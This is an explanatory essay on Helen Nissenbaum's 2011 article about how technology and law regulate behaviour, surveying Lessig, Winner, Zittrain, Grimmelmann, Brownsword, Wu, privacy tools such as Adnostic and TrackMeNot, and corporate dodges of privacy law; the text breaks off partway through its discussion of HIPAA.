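# Helen Nissenbaum's "From Preemption to Circumvention" (2011): how technology and law regulate behavior

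## What does it mean to say that technology regulates?

*From Preemption to Circumvention: If Technology Regulates, Why Do We Need Regulation (and Vice Versa)?* is a 2011 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, then at New York University, about two ways of shaping what people do. One is law, the rules that public authorities make and enforce. The other is technology, the features of software, machines and buildings that make some actions easy and others hard or impossible. The title raises the questions of why we need law if technology can steer conduct by itself, and why anyone should build a rule into a machine if law can do the job. On a plain reading, "preemption" means that technology can settle what people are able to do before any law applies, and "circumvention" means that it can help people get around an existing law.

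The article comes from a symposium that UC Berkeley's law school held on March 3, 2011, on how technology was changing regulators' work. According to the announcement, Bay Area Science's *Technology* (2011), Nissenbaum's keynote would consider when it is appropriate to move from conventional regulation to regulation by technology. The organizers called that move a "handoff", and three afternoon panels were to discuss the same question for the environment, privacy and risk management. The contents page of the printed issue, the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Complete Volume 26, Symposium 2011* (2011), lists her article next to one by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword on "technological management", his term for controlling conduct by removing options through design instead of issuing rules.

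By 2011, scholars had been arguing for about thirty years over the premise that technology regulates. Lawyers asked what controls behavior, while philosophers and scholars of technology asked whose interests a design serves.

### Four constraints on one driver

The lawyers' slogan "Code is law" is a chapter title in *Code v2* (2006), the law professor Lawrence Lessig's revised edition of his 1999 book. "Code" means the software and hardware that make up the internet. The slogan rests on a scheme in which four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture. The information-policy scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger explains this scheme in *Demystifying Lessig* (2008) before attacking it.

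A driver may want to go 50 miles an hour down a residential street. The law sets a limit of 30 and threatens a fine, which matters to the driver only insofar as there is some chance of getting caught. Neighbors who glare and a passenger who complains can't fine the driver, but a driver who cares what they think will slow down. Driving fast also burns more fuel, so high fuel prices make speeding more expensive. A speed bump is another constraint on the driver's speed.

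The speed bump works differently from the speed limit and the glare. In his 1997 essay *The Constitution of Code*, Lessig argued that law and norms work by threatening a penalty afterwards, while physical constraints act directly. A brick wall stops people whether or not they fear punishment. Similarly, a speed bump works even if no officer sees the car and the driver doesn't know the limit. It also jolts an ambulance as hard as any other speeding vehicle. Drivers can still take the bump at 50 if they are willing to wreck their suspension, whereas a limiter in the engine would leave them no choice. "Architecture" covers both devices, so it includes constraints that discourage an action and constraints that make it impossible.

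The four constraints also act on one another. A town council can regulate speeding directly by fining drivers. It can also order speed bumps, tax fuel or pay for a campaign that makes fast driving shameful, and in each case the law regulates through one of the other constraints. Lessig called this indirect regulation and expected governments to rely on it more and more. (In 1997 he counted three main constraints and mentioned markets only in a footnote.) His example was the Digital Telephony Act of 1994. Calls on the new digital telephone networks no longer followed a predictable path, which made wiretapping harder. Congress required telephone companies to choose a network design that the police could tap, rather than raising the penalties for crime to make up for the lost enforcement.

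Streets regulate behavior too, but Lessig thought the internet was a special case because code is "plastic", meaning easy to change. Somebody chose whether a site requires a password, whether users can post anonymously, whether a visit leaves a trace and whether messages can be encrypted, and could have chosen differently. Yet users experience these features much as they experience walls. Lessig called this "a kind of naturalized politics" because a political choice comes to feel like a fact of nature.

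He worried about that on democratic grounds. A legislature passes statutes slowly and in public, but a company's engineers can write an equivalent constraint into software without a vote and without telling anyone it is there. The danger grows when a government regulates this way. In *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms*, the lawyer Lee Tien treats this lack of transparency as a question of principle that goes beyond choosing the most effective tool.

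Joel Reidenberg, another law professor, anticipated Lessig in his 1998 article "Lex Informatica." Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, calls him the most important precursor of the slogan. Sonia Katyal explains in *Lex Reformatica* (2026) that the article's name echoes the *lex mercatoria*, the customary law of medieval merchants. Merchants who traveled between jurisdictions followed shared customs as well as local law. Reidenberg thought that technical standards and settings were becoming a comparable body of rules for the flow of information. Technologists write these rules, which hold across a network instead of within a territory, and the system applies them automatically, without a court.

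Reidenberg did not share the view, held by some people in the 1990s, that states could no longer regulate the internet. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, reads him as holding both that technology is a regulatory force in its own right and that law would still arise because people would need it.

### What a design favors

The second body of work starts from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner first published in 1980 and reprinted in a 1986 book. Winner (1986) used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and he argued that technical things can embody such arrangements in two ways. Sometimes the design of a device settles a dispute in a community, and a different design would have settled it differently. In other cases the technology requires, or at least suits, a certain kind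 of authority. The atom bomb was his clearest example of a requirement, since any state that keeps one needs a rigid chain of command around it, whatever its constitution. He reported a weaker claim about solar power, that it suits local and democratic control but does not require it.

A well-known example is the set of some two hundred overpasses that cross the parkways of Long Island, New York, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, the official who built them, wanted them low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. Poor and Black New Yorkers relied on buses, and the bridges helped to keep them away from Moses' public park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

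Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found the evidence thin. Caro's account of Moses' intention rests on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. American parkways routinely excluded buses and trucks. Long Island also had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, so nobody had to pass under the bridges to reach the sea. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in *Bruno Latour* (2022), a text published by the magazine Domus, grants that Moses meant to keep trucks off the parkways, but dismisses the racial reading as ideology and doubts that anyone can infer a designer's intention from a design.

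Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, later checked the bridge story by comparing bridge heights. He was sure that Moses was a bigot but doubted the story, as he explained in an article that Bunk republished as *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He compared twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses' Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period and found that those on Moses' road were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that those on the eastbound side averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and that four were under eight feet.

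The measurements are consistent with the engineer's story but do not prove it. Higher bridges cost more, and a builder has little reason to pay for them on a road closed to buses, but that does not explain why Moses built lower than his peers. The ban on buses does not refute the story, because a later official could repeal a ban far more easily than replace two hundred stone bridges. The intention is therefore plausible but unproven. Because there were other routes to the beach, the bridges had less effect than most retellings suggest.

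Winner's general claim doesn't depend on Moses, because in some of his better examples nobody planned the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use one. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Buses, buildings and sidewalks also shut disabled people out of public life, which Winner attributed mostly to neglect. He compared technical innovations to acts of legislation, because both set up a framework that people live within for generations. This view is close to Lessig's, which came well over a decade later.

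Nissenbaum started from Winner's idea, which she applied to computing in a short 2001 paper, "How Computer Systems Embody Values". She argued that scholars who study the social effects of computers cannot leave the technical details to others, since a system's architecture, algorithm or code may explain an ethical or political effect. Besides comparing society before and after a system is introduced, they have to examine the system to find out which feature helps or harms privacy, for example, and whether a different feature would have done the same job.

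A lawyer like Lessig could ask whether a speed bump slows cars and whether a camera and a fine would slow them better, while a philosopher like Nissenbaum could ask which values the bump favors, since it helps the child on the sidewalk but hurts the patient in the ambulance. Both questions often apply to the same objects, but not always. A flight of steps at the entrance to a library favors people who can climb, though nobody built it to control anyone's conduct. A password prompt plainly controls conduct, but its effect on privacy or openness depends on what it protects. *Legal and Technological Normativity* (Hildebrandt, 2008) draws a similar line between how a law or a device steers behavior and whether the steering is morally good.

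The difference matters when deciding whether to replace one tool with another. If a town cares only about control, a speed bump and a fine are substitutes, and it should choose the cheaper one. A town that also cares about values has to consider how each tool treats people, which can differ considerably even when both produce the same average speed.

### Is code really law?

Many lawyers have found the slogan "code is law" irritating. *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that if law is whatever regulates human behavior, then "physics is law, chemistry is law, fear is law", and so is human eyesight. A word that covers all of that tells us very little. The post suggests that law professors use the slogan mainly to remind themselves that code is important.

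As a point about the word "law", this seems right. It does less damage to the idea underneath. Lessig had already said in 1997 that nature regulates; his inability to see through walls was one of his own examples. What sets code apart is that people write it and can rewrite it. There is no one to petition about gravity, but someone decided that a website would log its visitors, and that person can be asked for reasons. The sensible course is to keep "regulation" for the broad idea and "law" for the rules of public authorities, and then to say exactly how code differs from both law and brick. The post itself recommends Grimmelmann for this purpose. Software, he argues, has four features that matter:

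- It is "ruleish": it applies a fixed rule mechanically, with no judgment about the case at hand.
- It may be opaque, so that people cannot tell what rule they are under. A speed bump at least sits in plain view.
- People cannot ignore it, as they can ignore a speed limit.
- It can fail suddenly.

Whether software is a good solution to a particular problem depends on how much each of these matters in that case. Knowing this is more useful than deciding whether code counts as law.

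Mayer-Schönberger's objection is more fundamental. He argues that in Lessig's account influence runs in one direction, with markets driving technology and technology then shaping society. Decades of research on technologies from bicycles to the telephone have found that influence runs both ways. His best example is the cookie, which Lessig also uses. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognize it later. In Lessig's version, the browser company Netscape invented cookies in 1994 for commerce, and tracking followed. Mayer-Schönberger says the engineers wanted to fix a technical problem, because the web had no memory from one page request to the next. By default, a cookie vanished when the user closed the browser. Online retailers then worked out how to make cookies last, and users and privacy groups objected. In 1997 the engineers wrote a new standard with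 more privacy protection, and the browser makers added controls for refusing cookies, though they faced no legal threat and had no obvious profit to gain. Users also influenced the iPod. Apple built it for music in 2001, a user demonstrated in 2003 how to load it with audio from the internet, and Apple added its own support for podcasts in 2005.

The best reply is that Lessig never held the crude version of the view. In the Digital Telephony Act, society reshaped a technology through Congress, and indirect regulation is the main theme of the 1997 essay. Grimmelmann also notes that, for Lessig, institutions can regulate software. Even Mayer-Schönberger concedes that Lessig explains at length how markets shape technology, but he objects that most of the shaping happens outside the market. The cookie story does expose a gap there. In Lessig's 1997 diagram, law acts on norms and on code, but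 norms do not act on code. Disapproval among users and engineers changed the browsers, so the diagram needs an arrow from norms to code.

The scheme still holds with that repair, but it is less useful for prediction. The retailers turned a short-lived memory aid into a tracking device largely by changing a default, so the intentions of a technology's makers are a poor guide to what it will regulate.

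## If technology regulates, why is law still needed, and the reverse?

In her title, Nissenbaum asks whether technology could replace law and whether law could replace technology. The organizers of the 2011 symposium, in the announcement on Bay Area Science, described code as a regulatory tool "in addition to formal law", which assumes that the two can work side by side. Whether they can depends on what each does that the other can't. Much of the best material on this comes from legal scholars who wrote about it before and after Nissenbaum, and from an advertising system she helped design.

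### Preemption

Before "preemption" appeared in Nissenbaum's title, Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, had used it in internet law to mean anticipating undesirable conduct and designing to prevent it. (In American constitutional law, the word instead refers to federal law overriding state law.) The speed bump is one of his examples. Most DVD players of the time added a signal to the picture that spoiled attempts to copy a film onto videotape. Microsoft's Zune music player let its owners beam songs to each other, but a shared song stopped working after three plays or three days. In both cases, the maker had anticipated what a copyright owner would complain about and designed the product to avoid the complaint, so nobody had to sue.

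If a device stays connected to its maker, regulators can have it changed after it is sold. In 2006 a federal court in Marshall, Texas, ordered the satellite company EchoStar, which had infringed the patents of the video-recorder firm TiVo, to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes. The boxes were already in customers' homes. The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote about it. He called it a "specific injunction" and distinguished it from preemption because a court had heard the case first. Preemption has no defendant or hearing because nobody has done anything yet.

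Zittrain called this prospect "perfect enforcement" and thought it should worry even people who are fond of law and order. Ordinary law leaves room for discretion, since police officers let things go and prosecutors drop cases. Zittrain cites the law professor William Stuntz, who found that judges in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries read the American Constitution's privacy protections in ways that made evidence hard to collect, and so made it harder to prosecute people for heresy and sedition. When a law is hard to enforce, people have some protection from it. Zittrain admits that this won't persuade anyone who likes the law in question, so he offers them two further arguments.

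A device built for easy enforcement can also be used where the law is weaker. A car whose microphone the FBI can switch on remotely, with a judge's order, will also sell in countries where nobody needs a judge's order. Enforcement by design also locks in mistakes. An Australian web host deleted all its clients' multimedia files every night unless the clients had given assurances about copyright in advance. The American government sponsored a service to help Iranians get past their own government's censorship, and the service blocked every site with "ass" in its name to keep out pornography. A clerk applying the same rule would probably have noticed that this also blocked the State Department's portal for its embassies, because "usembassy" contains those letters.

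Even though software is easy to fix, people still need law to challenge its mistakes. An engineer could repair the embassy filter in an afternoon, while a bad statute can last for decades, but the engineer has to hear about the problem and care about it. Someone who loses a court case can appeal, and the court has to deal with the appeal, but a person wrongly blocked by a filter has no such right unless a law provides one.

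Daniel Rosenthal's *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) found Zittrain's concern persuasive, but took up Zittrain's admission that "our instincts for when we object to such code are not well formed." Rosenthal's examples help to show why. Carmakers were testing cars that brake by themselves before an imminent collision. In early 2010, Apple used its control over customers' iPhones to remove sexually suggestive applications. Both companies were trying to prevent harm, but few people would object to the brakes, while many would object to a phone company making moral decisions for them. Everyone agrees that a crash is harmful, and a sensor can detect one coming. Adults disagreed about whether the applications were harmful at all, and Apple decided for them. Preemption is much easier to defend where people already agree on what they want to prevent and a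 machine can recognize it.

### What a court can do that a program can't

On the idea that "code is law," Grimmelmann thinks Lessig was right that software can constrain people as effectively as law does, but wrong to treat software as a kind of architecture. A program acts as directly as a wall, but it can also draw fine distinctions. Grimmelmann imagines a soda machine that serves only customers who have never hit or shaken another vending machine, a rule that would be hard to build into a wall. Software can therefore apply detailed rules, as law does, and enforce them bluntly, as a physical barrier does, and this combination causes the trouble.

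A rule such as "No more than 30 miles an hour" settles cases in advance, while a standard such as "Drive with reasonable care" requires somebody to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Software of the kind Grimmelmann describes can only apply rules, and it can only take account of facts the programmer thought of beforehand. If a driver needs to speed because there is a bleeding child in the back seat, a speed limiter will prevent it before anyone can explain, whereas a judge can take the child into account. A programmer who learns of the case later can only change the rule for future drivers. Copyright has the same difficulty on a larger scale. As Zittrain points out, it is often hard to say in advance whether a copy counts as "fair use", which American law permits, but copy protection has to allow or refuse the copy on the spot.

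A fixed rule can also be impossible to understand. The chess computer Deep Blue had a determined response to every position, but its programmers couldn't explain why it preferred one move to another. A judge who decided cases that way would have to give reasons, and a higher court could reject them. Rules in simpler software can also be hard to notice. When Grimmelmann wrote, most media players didn't let people save a video stream, and users could easily fail to realize that anyone had decided this, let alone that the decision usually served copyright holders.

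(He was writing in 2005, about programs that people wrote line by line. A modern language model can consider an excuse that its makers never anticipated, so rigidity is no longer a feature of all software. The opacity remains, and it arguably gets worse, because nobody can read off from such a model what rule it will follow tomorrow.)

Another difference is that people often get along by ignoring the law, but a program applies its rule to every case. Nineteenth-century whalers had at least three customs for deciding which ship owned a whale, depending on the species, the local waters and the equipment. Courts didn't interfere, because they act only when somebody brings a complaint. A program that assigned every whale to the first ship to harpoon it would have applied to each catch, and crews who preferred their own custom would have had to hand the whale over afterwards. In most cases nobody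 would have told the programmer that the rule was a nuisance. Prices and customs change when people are unhappy with them, and judges make exceptions, but a program keeps applying the same rule.

Finally, software is vulnerable to small errors. In one common programming language, typing one equals sign where two belong can open a security hole, and whoever gets in through it has the same control as the original programmer. A corrupt judge can also do a lot of damage, but only one case at a time. Grimmelmann concedes that punishment after the fact may still be necessary when somebody defeats a program, so the technical constraint still relies on a legal one.

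Grimmelmann still concludes that software is a good regulator for online auctions and electronic stock exchanges, where the rules are simple, everyone knows them, and the participants mainly want quick and cheap trades. He is much less happy with software that restricts what people do with films and music they have bought. If law and software were interchangeable, one would expect the cheaper one to be used in both settings. Instead, the choice depends on whether the activity can work under a rule that makes no exceptions.

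### What law can't do by itself: the case of Adnostic

The reason to build a rule into a machine, even when law can do the job, is that enforcing a law takes people. A court needs judges to hear cases, lawyers to argue them and officers to carry out the judgment, while a program that has handled one case can handle another at almost no cost. Nobody is going to prosecute a person who copies an office program for a friend, but Microsoft's activation system stopped the copy.

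Online privacy is a harder example because people break the rules out of sight. Advertising companies follow users from site to site, guess their interests, and choose ads accordingly. A statute could forbid this or require consent, but a regulator would then have to find out what many firms were doing with data on their own computers. In *Adnostic*, Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues (2010), including Nissenbaum, instead designed a system that lets advertisers target ads without users giving up their privacy. They observed that the public debate treated targeted advertising and privacy as inherently in conflict.

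It works roughly like this:

1. The user's own browser keeps track of the pages the user visits and builds a profile of interests. The profile stays on the user's computer.
2. When the user opens a page with space for an ad, the advertising network sends a batch of ads, say twenty, instead of choosing one.
3. The browser compares the batch with the profile and displays the ad that fits best. The network doesn't learn which one that was.

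This makes billing difficult, as Toubiana and colleagues note, because the network has to charge the right advertiser without knowing whose ad appeared. In their solution, the browser sends back twenty encrypted numbers, a 1 for the ad it displayed and a 0 for each of the others. The network can't read these numbers, but it can combine two of them to get an encryption of their sum, so it can keep an encrypted running total for each ad. At the end of the billing period, a separate party that holds the key decrypts only the totals. If 900 browsers displayed the seventh ad, its total is 900, and the advertiser pays for 900 views. Each browser also attaches a mathematical proof that its list contains exactly one 1 and the rest 0s, without revealing where the 1 is, so nobody can inflate a rival's bill by sending 1,000 instead.

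The Adnostic team built the targeting part of the system as a Firefox extension. With Adnostic, the ad network can do its business without ever receiving people's browsing histories, so it has much less to promise about them. A company's promise not to misuse those histories is only as reliable as the company and the regulator watching it.

But advertising networks don't have to use Adnostic. They can keep collecting users' browsing histories, and have a commercial reason to do so. A network could even use Adnostic to choose ads while still tracking users by other means. The party that holds the key could also collude with the network to decrypt individual lists instead of totals, which only a contract or a statute can discourage. And a user who clicks on an ad for a diabetes treatment, for example, still reveals an interest to the advertiser.

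Cryptography also doesn't address which audiences advertisers should be allowed to target. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) counts Adnostic among more than a dozen proposals for privacy-preserving advertising. It questions the ethics of campaigns directed at sensitive audiences, and says it is unclear how much advertisers can learn about those people from the figures they receive on their campaigns. A total of 900 views is one such figure. Adnostic can hide which 900 people saw the ad, but somebody still has to decide whether a lender may target desperate people, and it is better to make that decision in a legislature than in a browser extension.

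Neither software nor law can fully replace the other. The software keeps the browsing history away from people who would be tempted to use it, and law can require the software, police the keyholder and ban some campaigns altogether.

### The golf cart and the golfer

Roger Brownsword considers what happens if technology replaces rules. In one of his examples, which Ződi and Bódig (2025) discuss in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, golfers are first penalized for driving carts off the path. Later, they get carts with satellite positioning that can't leave the path. The grass is safer than before, and no one needs to enforce a rule.

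Regulating by technology has real attractions. In *Law, Technology and Society*, Brownsword considers a world in which design, instead of rules, controls crime, secures health and safety, and protects the environment. In a separate article, he describes two waves of disruption to law. New technology first leads people to see that existing rules are deficient, and then leads regulators to see that technological tools could support or replace the rules. According to the chapter *Technology As Regulation*, people are likely to support these tools out of discontent with law's "all too human" ways, and to resist them where the tools offend dignity or privacy, or where they don't trust whoever is promoting them.

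Brownsword worries about the effect on the golfer. A golfer can think about a rule, decide whether it is sensible, and obey it or not, but the new cart leaves the golfer nothing to decide. In Brownsword's terms, it no longer engages the golfer's "practical reason", the capacity to act on reasons, and whether the golfer agrees with the restriction stops mattering. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls government mandates of this kind "impossibility structures" and puts loss of autonomy first among their harms to the would-be offender, ahead of harms to privacy and bodily integrity. Elon University's *Michael Rich authors "Should We Make Crime Impossible?"* quotes him as saying that criminal law tells people they shouldn't do something, while these structures make it so that they can't. His main example is a system that detects alcohol in drivers, which could stop a drunk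 person's car from moving.

If the objection is simply that people need opportunities to do wrong so that they can choose not to, it is not very convincing. It would also count against locks and bank vaults, which remove options without seeming to stunt anyone's moral growth. Making it impossible to drive drunk protects pedestrians, and it is hard to see what the driver loses.

It does better on two other points. Sometimes breaking a rule is the right thing to do. A man who has had three glasses of wine may be the only person who can get his wife to hospital. A court can excuse him for driving, but a car that detects alcohol would not start. People also change bad laws by disobeying them in public, or by getting prosecuted and asking a court to strike the law down. Neither is possible if technology makes the law physically impossible to break. These losses matter more as such devices multiply.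 A single golf cart that restricts its driver has little effect, but a city that works the same way would leave its residents very few chances to disobey.

Designers can reduce the first problem. A car could offer an emergency override that records its use, and a court could then look into the emergency. Drivers would again be able to break the rule but might have to explain why, though some drunk drivers would claim false emergencies. That risk might well be too high for drunk driving, but it seems absurd not to accept the risk of misuse on a golf course. In either case, the override is worth having only if a legal process can review its use.

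### Will code replace law?

Some legal theorists think technology is already displacing law. William Lucy has written of the "death of law." Ződi and Bódig reply in the Cambridge Law Journal that it is "premature at best" to envisage technology taking over regulation completely.

Ződi and Bódig's main argument returns to the golf carts, where the old rule guided golfers. The new arrangement instead guides the people who design the carts, own them and choose their settings, and those people can comply or refuse. Brownsword describes technological management as "non-normative", meaning that it presents people with what is possible and impossible instead of telling them what they ought to do. Ződi and Bódig think this is misleading, because any scheme of regulation will guide some people by rules and confine others by design, and a change of scheme changes who belongs to each group.

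They also think that theorists compare code with the wrong kind of law. Software seems very different from law if you picture a contract dispute, with two sides arguing over what a clause means, but much of modern law is nothing like that. Some legal duties are general, such as the duty not to injure people through carelessness, which leaves everyone to work out how to be careful. Others are detailed, such as the duty to fit a building with a fire alarm of a certain specification. Detailed rules have multiplied since the 1960s and 1970s, and they are fairly easy to turn into checklists and then into software, so code is moving fastest into the part of law that already resembled it. Governments also have reason to encourage this, because voters keep demanding regulation but are less willing to pay for regulators.

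Lucy answers the point about designers by suggesting that systems that take their behavior from data may have no human designer who really chose that behavior. Ződi and Bódig call that hypothetical. Even if it happened, some company would still have chosen to install the system and would still profit from it, and a legislature could hold the company responsible on that basis. Ződi and Bódig accept that the situation would be different if nobody were responsible for what the technology does to people.

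Ződi and Bódig worry more about power than about concepts, and they find the best evidence on online platforms, where control by code is the default and users rarely deal with the state. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and to run a complaints procedure, but it leaves them largely free to decide how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules. Public authorities lack the money and technical expertise that a handful of large companies have. Ződi and Bódig find no guarantee that the authorities will keep control of the balance between law and technology.

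This seems a sound reply to the "death of law", though it helps the golfer less than it might appear to. Knowing that a rule guides the manufacturer is little help to a golfer whose cart won't go where it should. The golfer needs a way to hold the manufacturer accountable, such as a complaint that someone has to read or a court that can order a change of settings, and the cart's software won't provide one unless a law requires it.

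## How is technology used to get around law?

In American law, "circumvention" usually means breaking a technical lock on a film, a song or a program. The symposium issue of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that printed Nissenbaum's article also included Krzysztof Bebenek's article on the "anticircumvention regime", the rules against breaking such locks. Getting around a law is a different act, since a casino that moves its servers abroad escapes a gambling law without breaking any lock. Breaking a lock also may not infringe anyone's copyright, for example when a film teacher unlocks a DVD to show a clip in class.

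Nissenbaum's work covers circumvention by both the weak and the strong. She helped build two browser tools that make it harder for companies to track people, and she later co-wrote an account of how companies escape privacy law.

### The programmer as tax lawyer

Lessig had described code as a regulator. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the law professor Tim Wu pointed out that code can also be an "anti-regulatory mechanism", a tool that groups use to reduce the burden a law places on them. He compared the programmer to a tax lawyer, since both can look for gaps between a law's purpose and its actual reach but cannot rewrite the law itself.

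People who dislike a law can lobby or go to court to change it, or they can avoid it. One way to avoid it is evasion, which means breaking the law while lowering the odds of punishment, as a bank robber does by wearing a mask. The other is to find something legal that has the same effect. Wu borrows the legal scholar Leo Katz's word for this, "avoision". His example is a taxpayer who can't deduct a gift to her son and sets up a complicated loan instead.

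Wu works through the choice with a speeding driver. Driving at 80 miles an hour where the limit is 55 is worth $50 to this driver. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, so speeding costs $100 on average, and the driver obeys. Now suppose a shop sells a radar detector for $40 that always works. The expected fine drops to zero, and speeding leaves the driver $10 ahead. In general, people will pay for such a device when

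benefit of breaking the law > expected punishment that remains + price of the device.

Repealing the speed limit would be an even better bargain, since a $100,000 campaign split among 100,000 drivers would cost each only a dollar. But unlike a radar detector, which benefits only its buyer, repeal benefits every driver, including those who paid nothing, so most will wait for somebody else to pay. Wu concludes that organized groups tend to lobby, while large, scattered groups tend to avoid the law, often with a device or program that somebody else made for them.

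Wu's main case is file sharing. Copyright owners had long relied on gatekeepers, the publishers and record manufacturers, because nobody else could copy works on a large scale. Wu found hardly any cases before 1990 of copyright owners enforcing the law against people for copying at home. Napster, which claimed sixty million registered users at its height, let people trade songs but kept a central database of what was available, and eighteen record companies sued it. A pure peer-to-peer network has no company in the middle, and every user is both a consumer and a distributor, so copyright owners have to pursue users one by one. File-sharing programs also made trading songs with strangers feel like taping a record at home, which most people did not think of as stealing.

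Wu did not expect technology to get around most laws this way. Copyright was unusually vulnerable because it depended on gatekeepers and because few listeners felt bound by it. File sharers relied on other people to keep paying for music, since otherwise there would have been less to share. The people who benefit from a law can also fight back, as the record industry did with lawsuits and lobbying.

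### A law that protects locks

Technical locks are another defense against copying, but someone can usually break them, so Congress gave them legal protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also forbids making or selling tools designed mainly to defeat access controls or copy controls. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing, but not from the ban on tools. A person may therefore be allowed to bypass a lock but have no legal way to buy a tool for doing so.

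Courts disagree about what the section protects. In 2004 the garage-door company Chamberlain lost a case against Skylink, whose universal remote control could open Chamberlain's doors. The Federal Circuit reasoned that bypassing a lock violates the section only if the bypassing is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects, and homeowners who open their own garages don't infringe any copyright. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in a case about a program that automatically played the online game World of Warcraft. It held that the section gives owners a separate right to control access, whether or not anyone infringes a copyright.

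The Ninth Circuit's reading arguably fits the statute's text better, but it oddly lets a company in effect write a stricter rule than Congress wrote and have federal penalties enforce it. A lock can block a copy that would be fair use, and the law then penalizes anyone who gets past the lock. Under the Federal Circuit's reading, the law protects a lock only where copyright itself is at stake, which seems the more sensible policy.

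### Noise as self-defense

Someone who doesn't want a search engine to record their interests usually has no law to get around, because the law allows the record. In *PETs Must Be on a Leash* (2013), whose title refers to privacy-enhancing technologies, law professor Michael Froomkin explains that people in the United States who want privacy mostly have to arrange it for themselves. He describes a consumer guide, paid for by the Justice Department, with advice to memorize passwords and check that nobody is standing behind you at the cash machine.

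That advice is decent against thieves but not much help against a company that is allowed to watch. Froomkin lists three things a person can do. One is to change daily habits, but staying off Facebook doesn't stop friends from posting pictures of you there. Another is to contract for better terms, but mass-market companies offer standard contracts that nobody can negotiate. A few search engines do compete on privacy. They can do this because a search engine is cheap to run from abroad and lightly regulated. An American bank couldn't do the same, because the law requires it to collect a lot of information about its customers. The third option is to use technology.

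TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum and the programmer Daniel Howe released in 2006, runs automated searches in the background. It takes terms from news feeds, submits them to search engines at irregular intervals, and uses the results to generate more terms. The user's real searches go through as usual, so the search engine might record a user's question about back pain along with a dozen automated ones about football, tax and volcanoes.

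AdNauseam, which the two built with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, applies the same idea to advertising. It hides the ads on a page and clicks on them in the background. Someone who seems interested in everything is hard to profile, and because many advertisers pay by the click, the clicks can also cost somebody money. Unlike Adnostic, it doesn't need the advertising networks to cooperate.

Nissenbaum and the media scholar Finn Brunton defended this approach in their 2015 book *Obfuscation*. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. They justify it by pointing to the imbalance of power and knowledge between companies and users. Companies know a great deal about users, who can rarely find out what information a company holds about them or how it uses that information. Refusing to take part often means giving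 up a service they need. Nissenbaum and Brunton present obfuscation as a tool for people in this position, alongside better laws and stronger technical protection.

Critics have called obfuscation dishonest, wasteful and unfair to people who don't use it. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that much depends on what the noise is for and who bears the cost. That seems right, and it favors TrackMeNot over AdNauseam. TrackMeNot's fake searches deceive a company that had no strong claim to a true answer, and cost it next to nothing. AdNauseam's fake clicks may be charged to a small shop that bought an ad, while the advertising network keeps its commission, unless the network notices the clicks and cancels the charges. Obfuscators also free ride to some extent, much as Wu's file sharers do, because websites funded by targeted ads depend on the visitors who still let themselves be tracked.

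A more practical objection is that the noise may not work. In 2010 the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena tested TrackMeNot and found that a search engine with a short history of a user's searches could use ordinary machine-learning tools to pick out many of the real searches. People's searches have habits and themes that invented ones lack. Obfuscation can still make profiling someone harder, and it works as a protest, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a serious secret.

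In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from its store for Chrome browser extensions. According to the developers, Google told them that an extension should have a single purpose that is clear to users, and they objected that other ad blockers with several functions had stayed in the store. No legislature had banned AdNauseam, and people could still install it by hand, though few would go to the trouble. A few years earlier, Froomkin had pointed out that when a handful of companies dominate an industry, their policies limit people's choices much as legal rules do. Google also had an obvious interest in the decision, because it makes its money from advertising.

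### Two ways to dodge a privacy law

Wu expected code to matter most to individuals and disorganized groups, who had no other way of influencing the law. Large companies can afford lobbyists, but they also avoid laws. In *The Great Regulatory Dodge*, Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023) define a "regulatory dodge" as using what the law permits, along with technology and corporate structure, to get around the spirit or letter of a privacy law. They look at American federal law, which has separate privacy statutes for sectors such as health and finance instead of one general statute.

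They judge these laws by Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but sending the same results to an advertiser would violate the norms of medicine.

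A scoping dodge happens when a law applies to certain kinds of organization and a new kind does the same work without being covered. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, applies to insurers, certain data-processing companies, and health care providers that send health information electronically for particular transactions, mostly billing and administration. When Congress passed it in 1996, it covered nearly every doctor and hospital.

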